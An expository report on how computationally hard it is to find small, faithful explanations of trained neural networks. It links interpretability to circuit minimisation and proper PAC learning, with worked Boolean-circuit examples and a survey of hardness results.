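# The computational cost of finding small, faithful explanations of trained neural networks

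## What a compact, faithful explanation is and how its cost is measured

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers encoding a sentence or an image, combines them with a large set of constants called weights, and outputs other numbers. Programmers write the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but they don't choose the weights themselves, and usually nobody knows what method the finished network uses to reach its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which records only inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, under which people understand a network's decisions when knowledge of its mechanisms lets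 them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. One of its examples is a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), which learned a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers worked out only afterwards.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every weight exactly and can rerun or alter any step, yet still do not understand the system. They have the data but lack a shorter description. An explanation as long as the network would hardly help anyone, but shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to follow. Two older fields, circuit complexity and learning theory, have theorems about the very similar task of finding a small circuit that behaves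 like a given large one.

### Four choices that define the task

"Find a small, faithful explanation" becomes a definite problem only after someone fixes the language of the explanation, a limit on its size, the kind of faithfulness it must have, and the access to the network that the searcher enjoys. A toy case makes the effect of each choice visible. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that computes a function of bits, and its size is its number of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1; an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. Let the network be the circuit

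(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3),

which has three gates. The circuit x1 AND (x2 OR x3) gives the same output on all eight possible inputs and has two. No single gate will do, because the output depends on three bits and a gate takes only two, so two is the minimum.

How short an explanation can be depends on the language it is written in. Parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1, takes 19 gates on 20 bits if the language includes a gate for "exactly one of these two". Written as an OR of ANDs, the same function needs 524,288 terms. Interpretability researchers use several languages, including lists of labelled features, pseudocode and plain prose. The most common is the subnetwork, a subset of the network's units or connections. Interpretability papers call this a "circuit", but this report uses that word only for Boolean circuits, except in names and quotations.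 *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into isolating a minimal subnetwork responsible for some behaviour and then giving its parts a human-readable meaning. The first step is a search problem, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses its complexity.

There are also several ways to measure an explanation's size. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists the number of entities the explanation posits, its description length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice the choice is between entities and bits. This choice hardly matters for Boolean circuits. *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the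 Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) shows that a circuit with s gates and n inputs can be written in at most (s + 1)(7 + log₂(n + s)) bits, so the number of bits grows almost in proportion to the number of gates. For neural networks, the two measures can differ greatly. The internal vectors of GPT-2, an early language model, have 768 coordinates, so a "feature" that an explanation counts as one entity may take 768 numbers to specify.

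The choice of how to define faithfulness causes the most trouble. The strictest requirement on outputs is exact equivalence, which means that the explanation agrees with the network on every possible input. The explanation x1 AND (x2 OR x3) meets this requirement. A weaker requirement is faithfulness on a distribution, which allows disagreement on a small fraction of inputs drawn from a stated source. If x2 always equals x3 in the data, then x1 AND x2 is right every time and uses one gate. But changing x3 alone can produce the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, for which the network outputs 1 and this explanation outputs 0. If all eight inputs were equally likely, the explanation would be wrong one time in eight. Circuit theorists have studied such relaxations for half a century. *Information Theory and the Complexity of Switching Networks* (1975) concerns how much smaller a circuit can be when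 some entries of a function's truth table are left unspecified or may be wrong.

Something similar happens in language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a short list of active features with readable labels. Replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym could reduce the overlap between GPT-2's twenty strongest features before and after the change to 0.27 in the worst layer (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either). Part of this drop comes from GPT-2 itself, since its next-word prediction also changed for 21% of these paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff propose requiring the stand-in to stay within a fixed distance δ of the original computation for every input in a neighbourhood of the sentence, which is stricter than requiring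 good average performance but weaker than requiring exact equivalence.

All of these requirements concern agreement between values that the unaltered network computes. Interventional faithfulness also requires agreement to persist when someone alters an internal part of the network and makes the matching change in the explanation. The usual test, used in the interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025), is the interchange intervention. The tester runs the network on one input while giving one internal part the value it would have had on another input, does the same to the matching part of the explanation, and compares the outputs. Many such swaps yield a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces the history of this score.

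The two-gate circuit, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), fails this test even though it is exactly equivalent to the network. If the network runs on the input 000 but its gate (x1 AND x2) is set to 1, the value it has on the input 111, the output becomes 1. The matching swap in the circuit sets its OR gate to 1, but the output stays at 0 because x1 is still 0. The test also fails if the OR gate is matched to the network's other AND gate, or to both at once. Matching it to the input wires x2 and x3 would pass, but that test intervenes on none of the network's gates, so a score of this kind means little without knowing which parts were matched. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which concerns outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to correspond.

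For subnetworks, Barez and colleagues describe two further tests. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when the tester sets everything outside the subnetwork to reference values. Necessity is the share lost when the tester sets the subnetwork itself to reference values. The two scores can differ completely. On data where x2 equals x3, the gate (x1 AND x2) is fully sufficient because every answer is still right when the tester holds the other AND gate at 0. Its necessity is zero because the other AND gate gives the same output, so turning this one off loses no performance.

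The last choice is what kind of access the searcher has. With sample access the searcher sees labelled examples, with query access the searcher picks inputs to test, and with weight access the searcher reads the parameters. If every example has x2 equal to x3, no number of samples can distinguish x1 AND x2 from x1 AND (x2 OR x3), but a single query at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 can. A searcher who can read the gates needs no tests, because they can see that x1 occurs in both AND gates and factor it out. Interpretability researchers often have weight access, but much of learning theory assumes only samples or queries. This includes most work on proper learning, where the answer must stay about as small as the target. A hardness theorem for samples need not hold for someone who can read the weights.

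### Whether a small explanation exists

Discussions of interpretability often conflate whether a network has a small explanation, which is a property of the function it computes, with how hard that explanation is to find, which depends on algorithms. For example, a circuit with a million gates and 100 input bits might output 0 on every input. Its smallest explanation is then "always 0", which needs no gates. Confirming this requires ruling out an output of 1 on all of the roughly 10^30 possible inputs. Deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1 is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known method that is fast in all cases.

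Every network has at least one faithful explanation, which is its own computation written out step by step. Finding this trace requires no search, and it passes every test above, including interventions. In the toy case, the trace is the three-gate circuit itself. For a network with a billion weights, it is a list of billions of multiplications and additions, which is what people failed to understand in the first place. The open question for any network is how much shorter than the trace a faithful explanation can be, and a claim to have explained the network means little unless it compares the two lengths.

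Most functions cannot be computed by much smaller circuits. The counting argument for this goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949. There are 2^n possible inputs of n bits, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Rao (2018), in *Lecture 3*, bounds the number of circuits with s gates by counting the choices for each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. There are at most 4s² options per gate, and so at most (4s²)^s circuits, which is less than 2^(3s log s). When s = 2^n/(3n), there are fewer circuits than functions, so some functions have no circuit of that size. When s = 2^n/(4n), the circuits compute at most 1 in 2^(2^(n−2)) functions. For n = 20, this means circuits of about 13,000 gates compute at most one in 2^262,144 functions.

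The bound is nearly tight. A circuit that implements a lookup table by branching on one bit at a time can compute any function using fewer than 10 · 2^n gates, and in 1958 Oleg Lupanov found a construction that needs only about 2^n/n. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) proves that almost all functions need about 2^n/n gates and that none needs much more.

*Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (Kumar, 2025) applies the same counting argument to circuits that may be wrong on some inputs. A random function still needs a number of gates proportional to 2^n/n, even if the circuit has to be right on only 52% of inputs. The number of gates falls substantially only when the required accuracy is close to 50%. A circuit that beats a coin flip by a small margin γ needs roughly γ²2^n/log(γ²2^n) gates, plus a term proportional to n.

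Trained networks do not compute typical functions. A network that takes in thousands of bits and fits on a computer is already far smaller than 2^n/n, so the counting argument neither rules out nor guarantees a much shorter explanation of it. For nearly all particular functions, no one can currently prove that a much shorter explanation doesn't exist. Xu reports that the strongest known lower bound on circuit size for any explicit function in NP (a class of problems defined below) is about 3.1n gates. The "smallest" explanation of a sizeable network therefore usually means the smallest that anyone has found.

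### How to state the cost of finding one

Complexity theory measures cost by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, which here is the description of the network. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of that length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether some circuit of at most s gates agrees with the network on 10,000 given examples is in NP, because the circuit itself serves as the proof and an algorithm can check it by running it on the examples. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm that solves all cases only if P = NP, which few researchers expect.

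If the explanation must match the network exactly, the question becomes whether there is a circuit of at most s gates such that, for all inputs, the circuit agrees with the network. Producing a circuit is no longer enough to prove that the answer is yes, because checking it may require testing 2^n inputs. Problems of this "there is ... such that for all ..." form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which theorists think is harder than NP. Being able to answer any NP question instantly would make a proposed circuit easy to check, but we would still have to search for the circuit.

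Checking faithfulness on a distribution takes far less computation than checking it on every input. If an explanation agrees with the network on 300 fresh random samples from the distribution, one can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 1%, however many inputs there are. This holds only if the explanation was fixed before the samples were drawn, and it does not speed up the search for an explanation.

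Someone looking for the smallest explanation might settle for one that is close to it in size. The approximation ratio is the size found divided by the smallest possible size, so the three-gate circuit, used as its own explanation, has a ratio of 1.5. Some problems that are NP-hard to solve exactly have fast algorithms that guarantee a small ratio, but for others it is NP-hard to guarantee even a large one.

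The search may be slow only when the explanation is large. Suppose that an explanation consists of k of a network's N units. For k = 10 and N = 1,000, trying every subset of k units takes about 2.6 × 10^23 attempts, while an algorithm that ran in 2^k · N steps would need about a million. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of N, where f may grow very fast but depends only on k. For interpretability, this may matter more than NP-hardness, because people care about small explanations.

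NP-hardness is also a worst-case notion. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a fast method that works on every network, and a single family of contrived networks is enough to prove it. Average-case hardness is the stronger claim that every fast method fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography depends on average-case hardness because a cipher must be hard to break for typical keys, not just a few. Training also draws networks from a distribution, but nobody has managed to describe it mathematically, and a worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether the networks that training produces are among the hard ones.

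## Why finding a small explanation is equivalent to proper learning

Learning theorists have studied a problem closely related to this search since 1984, when Leslie Valiant defined probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys work on this model. An unknown function f assigns a label, 0 or 1, to each input drawn from a distribution D. A learning algorithm receives m labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis that must disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. It may fail with small probability δ, since the examples might be unrepresentative. The algorithm is told that f belongs to a certain class, such as the functions computable by circuits with at most s gates. It is not told D and must succeed for every possible D.

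A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the same class as the target function, so if the target is a circuit with s gates, the hypothesis may use only about s gates. An improper learner may output any hypothesis that predicts accurately and runs quickly.

The search for a small, faithful explanation of a network has the same goal as proper learning, which is to find a small circuit that agrees with a given function on most inputs from a distribution D. The explainer starts with much more information, because it can read the network's weights while the learner has only samples. Even so, a fast algorithm for either task that works in all cases would yield a fast algorithm for the other, with nearly the same guarantee on size.

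This equivalence has no standard citation. It follows in a few steps from three papers: *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, a 1988 paper by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, and *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992), by Board and Pitt. Some later works come close to stating it. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) describes learning a class of circuits as the search version of determining a function's minimum circuit size. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (Raviv, 2013) proves a related result for exact learning. If a class of models has a proper, exact learner and an algorithm that minimises any given model, both running in time 2^O(n), then one can find the smallest model of a function from its full truth table in time polynomial in the table's length.

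### From a learner to a minimiser

Suppose that a fast proper learner exists. To explain a circuit C on a distribution D, we draw m inputs from D, run C on each to get its label, and give the labelled inputs to the learner. The learner returns a small circuit that agrees with C on all but a fraction ε of inputs from D. This takes m runs of C plus the learner's running time, and it requires only a way to draw inputs from D. Because the procedure never looks inside C, the equivalence covers only outputs, and the small circuit is not guaranteed to match C under interventions.

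"Small" here is relative to s, the number of gates in the smallest circuit that agrees with C on every input that D can produce. (In the toy case where x2 always equals x3, s is 1.) C may have millions of gates, but the learner receives the same labels that the s-gate circuit would give, so its guarantee applies with s as the size of the target. If s is unknown, one can run the learner with s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first output that passes a test on fresh samples.

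The comparison has to be with a circuit that makes no mistakes on D. If the best small explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs, no small circuit fits every label, and the learner faces agnostic learning, which can be far harder. Servedio reports that for linear threshold functions, which take a weighted vote of their inputs, it is NP-hard to find one that fits 51% of a data set even when some such function fits 99%.

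### From a minimiser to a learner

Now suppose there is a fast minimiser that takes any circuit and any distribution and returns a nearly smallest circuit that is faithful on that distribution. A learner has only m labelled examples, but it can build a circuit from them to give to the minimiser. For each example with label 1, it uses AND gates to check whether the input matches that example bit by bit. It then joins all the checks with OR gates. The resulting circuit is a lookup table that gives the right label on all m examples and outputs 0 on every other input. Each check takes about n gates for n-bit inputs, so the circuit has at most about nm gates.

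The learner then runs the minimiser on this table, using the uniform distribution over the m examples and a permitted error below 1/m. Each example has probability at least 1/m, so a circuit that got even one wrong would exceed the permitted error. The minimiser must therefore return a circuit that is right on all m examples. That circuit must also be small, because f has a circuit with s gates, which agrees with the table on every example. Pitt and Valiant used the same technique in 1988, running a learner on the uniform distribution over a fixed sample to force it to fit the whole sample.

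The learner now has a small circuit that fits its examples, but its task is to predict f on new inputs from D. Fitting the examples is not enough for that, since a lookup table of the examples fits them too and is useless on new inputs. The circuit does better on new inputs because it is small.

### Why a short hypothesis generalises

Blumer and colleagues proved that a fast method for finding a nearly minimum hypothesis consistent with any set of observations is enough for PAC learning. A textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, gives the proof, which takes a few lines. Suppose that a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs from D. The chance that it nevertheless fits m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the learner's output always comes from a set of N possible hypotheses, settled before the examples arrive, then the chance that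 any of the bad ones fits is at most N · e^(−εm). That is no more than δ once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose a function has a circuit of 1,000 gates on 100 input bits. Frandsen and Miltersen's encoding describes such a circuit in about 17,120 bits, so the number of such circuits, N, is at most about 2^17,120, and ln N is at most about 11,870. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the bound gives 100 × (11,870 + 3), or about 1.2 million examples, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^30 possible inputs. The lookup table for those examples would have up to 119 million gates, and the minimiser would have to reduce it to around 1,000.

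The minimiser doesn't have to find the smallest circuit. If it returned 10,000 gates instead of 1,000, the learner would need about 14 million examples. At 1% error, the bound requires 69 labels for every bit in the hypothesis's description. A table of the examples takes 101 bits per label, so it never satisfies the bound, however many examples the learner collects.

The hypothesis may grow with the number of examples, as long as it grows more slowly than they do. An Occam algorithm is a fast algorithm that, given m examples of a function with s gates, returns a hypothesis that fits all of them and has size at most s^a · m^b, for constants a and b with b below 1. (The textbook chapter writes (ns)^a instead of s^a, which makes little difference for a function that depends on all n inputs, since it needs at least n − 1 gates.) The number of examples required then grows roughly as (s^a/ε)^(1/(1−b)),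 which climbs steeply as b approaches 1. If the minimiser's output had 1,000 · √m gates, the 1.2 million examples of the previous calculation would become about 7 trillion, and the circuit would have 2.7 billion gates. This still counts as successful learning under the theorem, because every quantity is polynomial, but the circuit would be worthless as an explanation of a 1,000-gate function.

For some simple classes, efficient Occam algorithms exist and come fairly close to the minimum size. The textbook chapter works through conjunctions, which are ANDs of input bits or their negations. Finding the shortest conjunction that fits a sample is a version of the set cover problem, because each bit in the AND rules out some of the negative examples and together the chosen bits must rule out all of them. Set cover is NP-hard to solve exactly, but a greedy method that keeps adding whichever bit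 rules out the most remaining negative examples uses at most about ln m times the minimum number of bits, where m is the number of examples. If the true rule involves 5 bits out of 1,000 and there are 10,000 examples, the greedy method returns fewer than 50 bits.

### How much slack the equivalence allows

A learner's output may grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, which is a problem when the goal is a circuit that fits every example. Suppose the output's size is proportional to 1/ε². Fitting a million examples perfectly requires ε below one in a million, which puts 1/ε² above 10^12, far larger than the sample. Board and Pitt avoid this by running the learner with a moderate error and adding a small table of exceptions to correct its mistakes. With ε = 1%, 1/ε² is only 10,000, and the hypothesis gets at most 10,000 of the million examples wrong. In general, if the output grows as (1/ε)^k,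 setting ε = m^(−1/(k+1)) for m examples makes the hypothesis and the table both grow as m^(k/(k+1)), where the exponent is below 1.

The method works for every class that is closed under exception lists, meaning that one can correct a member on any finite list of inputs and get another member that is not much larger. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, lists Boolean circuits, formulas, decision trees and finite automata among the classes with this property. Board and Pitt's original theorem allowed hypotheses to grow as the required confidence increased, but Blumer and colleagues' definition of Occam algorithms does not. Keinath-Esmail proves that the result also holds under this stricter definition.

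One can rewrite any fast predictor as a circuit with not many more gates than the predictor takes steps. An improper learner for unrestricted circuits is therefore also a proper one with a very generous size limit, and Board and Pitt's patching turns it into an Occam algorithm. So if an explanation of size s^a · m^b is good enough, finding one is equivalent to learning circuits with hypotheses of any form. The distinction between proper and improper learning starts to matter when the size limit is tight, such as 2s gates, or when the explanation must be in a restricted language. Interpretability researchers usually want a tight limit, a restricted language, or both.

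### What reading the code adds

Suppose an algorithm could read the gates of any circuit and quickly find a nearly minimal explanation of it. A learner with only examples could then write them into a table, run the algorithm on the table, and do just as well. So in the worst case, weight access gives no advantage over sample access, because the circuit may be nothing more than a table of samples. Query access doesn't help either, because outside the sample the table always outputs 0, whatever f does there. "Advantage" here means the difference between polynomial time and something slower, so reading the circuit might still make a search a thousand times faster.

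Full access to a function can be of little help in finding a small decision tree, which tests one input bit at a time and branches on the answer. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, note that learning from queries also models converting an accurate but inscrutable predictor into a readable one. They prove that finding a smallest tree is NP-hard even for a learner that can query the function anywhere and may be wrong on a small constant fraction of inputs. The proof still works if the learner receives complete descriptions of the function and the input distribution, even when the function is described by a decision tree that is larger than necessary.

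Their result is in one way stronger than the lookup-table argument, because it holds even under the assumption that the function has a small tree that is right on all inputs. A lookup table usually has no such small equivalent, only a small circuit that agrees with it on the sample. The assumption can make queries very useful. Koch and colleagues describe an older hardness proof in which the hidden function is an OR of a few input bits. Finding the shortest such OR from random examples is as hard as set cover, but a learner with queries can set one bit to 1 at a time and see which ones change the output.

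The code can also matter in a different task, white-box learning, where the learner receives the code of the program that generates its labelled examples. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) connect this access to the problem of inverting one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

### Where the argument stops

The minimiser in this argument must work for any distribution the learner gives it. The argument fails if the minimiser only has to work for one fixed distribution. For example, under the uniform distribution over all 100-bit inputs, with a table of 1.2 million rows, the explanation "always 0" is wrong on fewer than one input in 10^24. A minimiser could correctly return that explanation, and the learner would gain nothing from it.

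Learning is easier under some fixed distributions. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of input bits or their negations. Under the uniform distribution, a term with 20 bits outputs 1 on about one input in a million, so a learner can ignore long terms and search only for short ones. Servedio gives the resulting running time as n^O(log(n/ε)) for formulas with polynomially many terms, compared with roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) for the best known method that handles every distribution. The gap is larger for decision trees. Koch and colleagues cite an algorithm that uses queries to find small trees under the uniform distribution in almost polynomial time, while the fastest known algorithm for arbitrary distributions takes exponential time.

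This escape is often unavailable in practice, because interpretability researchers often judge an explanation on a finite list of prompts, and the lookup-table argument uses a uniform distribution over just such a list. A version of the equivalence also holds under the uniform distribution over all inputs. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) compares learning a function from queries with compressing it when its entire truth table is available. For the usual circuit classes, it shows that a randomised algorithm can do one of these tasks within the time allowed (sub-exponential for the learner) if and only if a randomised algorithm can do the other. Seeing all 2^n answers therefore gives no advantage in principle. The learner is improper, so the theorem does not cover finding explanations of nearly minimal size.

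The argument also fails if the explanation must be exactly equivalent. A minimiser that must preserve the table on every input has to reproduce all its zeros outside the sample, and the smallest circuit that does this may be nothing like f. A learner's output, meanwhile, may still be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, so it is not an exact explanation. Exact equivalence also makes it matter much more whether one can read the circuit or only query it. Consider a circuit that outputs 1 on a single secret 100-bit input. It takes 99 AND gates and perhaps some negations, and anyone who reads the wiring can see the secret. Someone who can only query the circuit would need about 2^99 tries on average to find it. For approximate learning under the uniform distribution, the secret would hardly matter, since "always 0" is almost perfect.

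Aaronson's *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* also distinguishes approximate from exact learning. If P = NP, approximate learning of circuits takes polynomial time. For exact learning, he describes an algorithm by Bshouty and colleagues that gets instant answers to NP questions about the function. It repeatedly looks for an input on which at least a third of the remaining candidate circuits give the wrong output. Each such input eliminates those candidates, so for circuits of 1,000 gates and 100 inputs there are at most about 30,000 rounds. When no such input is left, a majority vote among randomly chosen remaining circuits gives the right answer on every input. Applied to a given circuit with n inputs, the method finds an equivalent one whose size is within a factor of about n/log n of the minimum.

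Finally, the argument requires a minimiser that accepts arbitrary lookup tables. If the family of circuits to be explained contains no such tables, a fast minimiser for that family need not produce a learner. Finite automata are one family where reading the description helps. Trained networks may be another, depending on how much they resemble tables, but a class of very simple formulas shows that a network doesn't have to be a table to be hard to explain.

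### Three-term formulas, and the difference between training and explaining

A three-term DNF formula is an OR of three terms, such as

(x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x2).

Pitt and Valiant founded the study of how hard proper learning is, and Servedio uses these formulas to illustrate their method. The proof starts from graph colouring, the NP-hard problem of giving each point in a set, some of them joined by edges, one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Each point i becomes an example with label 1 whose bits are all 1 except for a 0 in position i. Each edge between i and j becomes an example with label 0 whose bits are all 1 except for 0s in positions i and j.

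If the graph has a colouring, some three-term formula fits all these examples. The term for red is the AND of every bit whose point is not red, and the terms for the other two colours are built the same way. The example for a red point has its only 0 in a position that the red term leaves out, so that term outputs 1, and so does the formula. In the example for an edge, the two 0s belong to points of different colours, so every term includes at least one of them and the formula outputs 0. For a triangle with three differently coloured points, this gives the formula above.

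Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a colouring, in which each point is coloured by a term that outputs 1 on its example. Suppose two joined points i and j got the same term. The term can't contain x_i, which is 0 in the example for i, or NOT x_i, because x_i is 1 in the example for j. So the term doesn't depend on x_i. The edge's example differs from the example for j only in that bit, so the term outputs 1 there too. But the edge's example is labelled 0, which is a contradiction, so joined points must get different colours.

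A fast proper learner would therefore solve the colouring problem. One can run the learner on the uniform distribution over the examples, with the permitted error set too low to allow even one mistake, and check whether the formula it returns fits every example. The learner may use randomness, so this shows only that no fast proper learner exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

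Improper learning of the same functions is easy. A 3-CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three bits or negations. Every three-term DNF formula equals a 3-CNF formula with one clause for each way of choosing one bit or negation from each term. The triangle's formula becomes (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3) after removing redundant clauses. A learner can find a 3-CNF formula by starting with every possible clause and deleting each one that outputs 0 on an example with label 1. This never deletes a clause of the true formula, so the result is also correct on the examples with label 0.

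The formula that is easy to find can be much larger. A formula with three terms of 30 bits each turns into as many as 27,000 clauses. With 100 input bits, the Occam bound at 1% error and 95% confidence requires about 33,000 examples if the hypothesis is a three-term formula, and about 91 million if it may contain any of the 1.3 million possible clauses. But no known fast algorithm always finds the three-term formula.

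Successful training of a neural network resembles improper learning, because the programmers accept any weights that predict well, and the network may be far larger than the rule behind the data. Explaining the network means finding something close to the size of that rule, which is proper learning. Successful training is therefore not evidence that finding an explanation takes little computation.

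Having a trained network doesn't necessarily make the second step easier, as the colouring examples show. For any graph, the AND of the clauses (x_i OR x_j), one for each edge, fits all the examples. This formula is easy to write down and read because it is just the list of edges. Finding a three-term formula that agrees with it on the examples is still as hard as colouring the graph. The hardness comes entirely from requiring three terms, since someone who accepts a list of clauses already has a good explanation.

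The same reasoning applies to trained networks. A network's weights are computed from the training data and some random numbers, so anyone who has the data can repeat the training and get weights of the same kind. Suppose the network fits its training examples exactly and a fast algorithm can find a nearly minimal circuit that agrees with it on those examples. Training the network and then running that algorithm is a proper learner, with the trained network replacing the lookup table. So if training succeeds in reasonable time on some source of data but proper learning is hard on it, finding a small explanation of the trained network is hard too. Finding one can be easy only if the network's training data is easier than the data in the hardness proofs.

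## How hard circuit minimisation and learning are known to be

Finding a small circuit that is faithful on a distribution is as hard as proper learning, so a hardness theorem about either task also applies to explanation. The table lists the main results, which differ in what the searcher starts with and how far the answer may exceed the minimum size. Nearly all of them depend on an unproved assumption. This is unavoidable because every task in the table would have a fast algorithm if P = NP. Here n is the number of input bits, s is the size of the smallest circuit, N is the length of the truth table, and "fast" means polynomial-time.

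| Given | Asked | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula | The smallest exactly equivalent formula | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy; no fast algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| A circuit, plus instant answers to NP questions | An exactly equivalent circuit with O(sn + n log n) gates | A fast randomised algorithm exists | None |
| A full truth table | The minimum circuit size | No fast algorithm; NP-hardness unproved | One-way functions exist |
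| A full truth table | The minimum formula size | No fast algorithm | Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted in October 2026 |
| A truth table with blanks | The minimum circuit size, within a factor of (log N)^ε | NP-hard under randomised reductions | NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms |
| A program that generates labelled examples | The length of the shortest program that fits them, within a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^O(1)) | NP-hard under randomised reductions | NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms |
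| Examples of a monotone formula of size n | A monotone circuit, possibly much larger, that predicts well | Takes at least n^Ω(log n) steps | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, also refuted |
| Queries to a threshold circuit | Any accurate predictor | No fast algorithm | Threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions |
| Queries to a constant-depth ReLU network | Any accurate predictor on Gaussian inputs | No fast algorithm | Threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions |

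### Minimising a formula or a circuit

A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so it can be written on a single line. In the Minimum Equivalent Expression problem, the task is to decide, given a formula and a number k, whether some formula of size at most k gives the same output on every input. A standard 1979 textbook on NP-completeness listed the problem's complexity as open. In *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008), David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved that it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem at that level. Their proof uses Turing reductions, which may call the minimiser many times and choose each call based on earlier answers. The result holds for formulas of unlimited depth and for every fixed depth from 3 up. The depth-2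 case dates from 1998, according to Buchfuhrer's *The complexity of formula minimization* (2008).

This problem is hard even though the searcher can read the whole formula, so access to a network's weights does not make exact minimisation easy. The theorem covers only formulas, but an exact minimiser for general circuits would solve satisfiability, because it would reduce a circuit to the constant 0 exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1.

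The problem becomes easier for a searcher who accepts a larger circuit and has an NP oracle, which is a source of instant answers to NP questions. In practice, SAT solvers serve as the oracle on the instances they can solve. *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning* (Bshouty et al., 1996) gave the algorithm, whose rounds of elimination the previous section described. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) traces it to Nick Littlestone's halving algorithm, which takes the majority vote of all remaining candidates. There are far too many candidates to list, but an NP oracle makes it possible to draw a modest random sample whose vote is close enough to the full one. If the searcher has the original circuit, the oracle also finds inputs on which the vote is wrong, because whether two circuits ever differ is an NP question.

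Tamon gives the size of the final circuit as O(sn + n log n), where the O hides a constant factor. This is slightly looser than the factor of n/log n that Aaronson reports. If the smallest circuit has s = 1,000 gates and n = 100 inputs, the final circuit has on the order of 100,000 gates, which would be far smaller than a network with a billion. It would pass every test of its outputs, but it would be a strange explanation because it contains no single mechanism to read. It takes a vote among many circuits that each fit the evidence collected so far but need not be right on their own.

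Restricting the output to a particular language makes learning harder here too. When the target is a DNF formula with s terms, the algorithm returns a formula of size O(sn²/log² n) with three alternating layers instead of two. Dana Angluin had already shown that the number of layers cannot be reduced to two.

This upper bound limits the hardness results anyone can hope to prove. Finding a circuit within a factor of about n of the smallest possible size is no harder than NP, so the second level of the polynomial hierarchy matters only for finding smaller circuits than that.

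### Minimising from a truth table

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) asks whether a circuit with s gates can compute a given function, where the input is the number s and the function's entire truth table. For 20 input bits, the table has about a million rows. The problem is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked row by row in time polynomial in the table's length. Whether it is NP-hard is one of the oldest questions in the field. According to *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, reportedly delayed publishing his theory because he hoped to include a proof that MCSP is NP-hard. The question was still open in June 2026, when *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) reviewed its status.

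Oliveira and Santhanam cite a proof that a fast algorithm for MCSP would give a fast algorithm for factoring integers. Allender and Hirahara show in *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems* that, if one-way functions exist, estimating the minimum circuit size to within a factor of N^(1−o(1)) is neither easy nor NP-complete. This factor is nearly N, the length of the truth table, so even a very crude estimate is hard to compute under this assumption.

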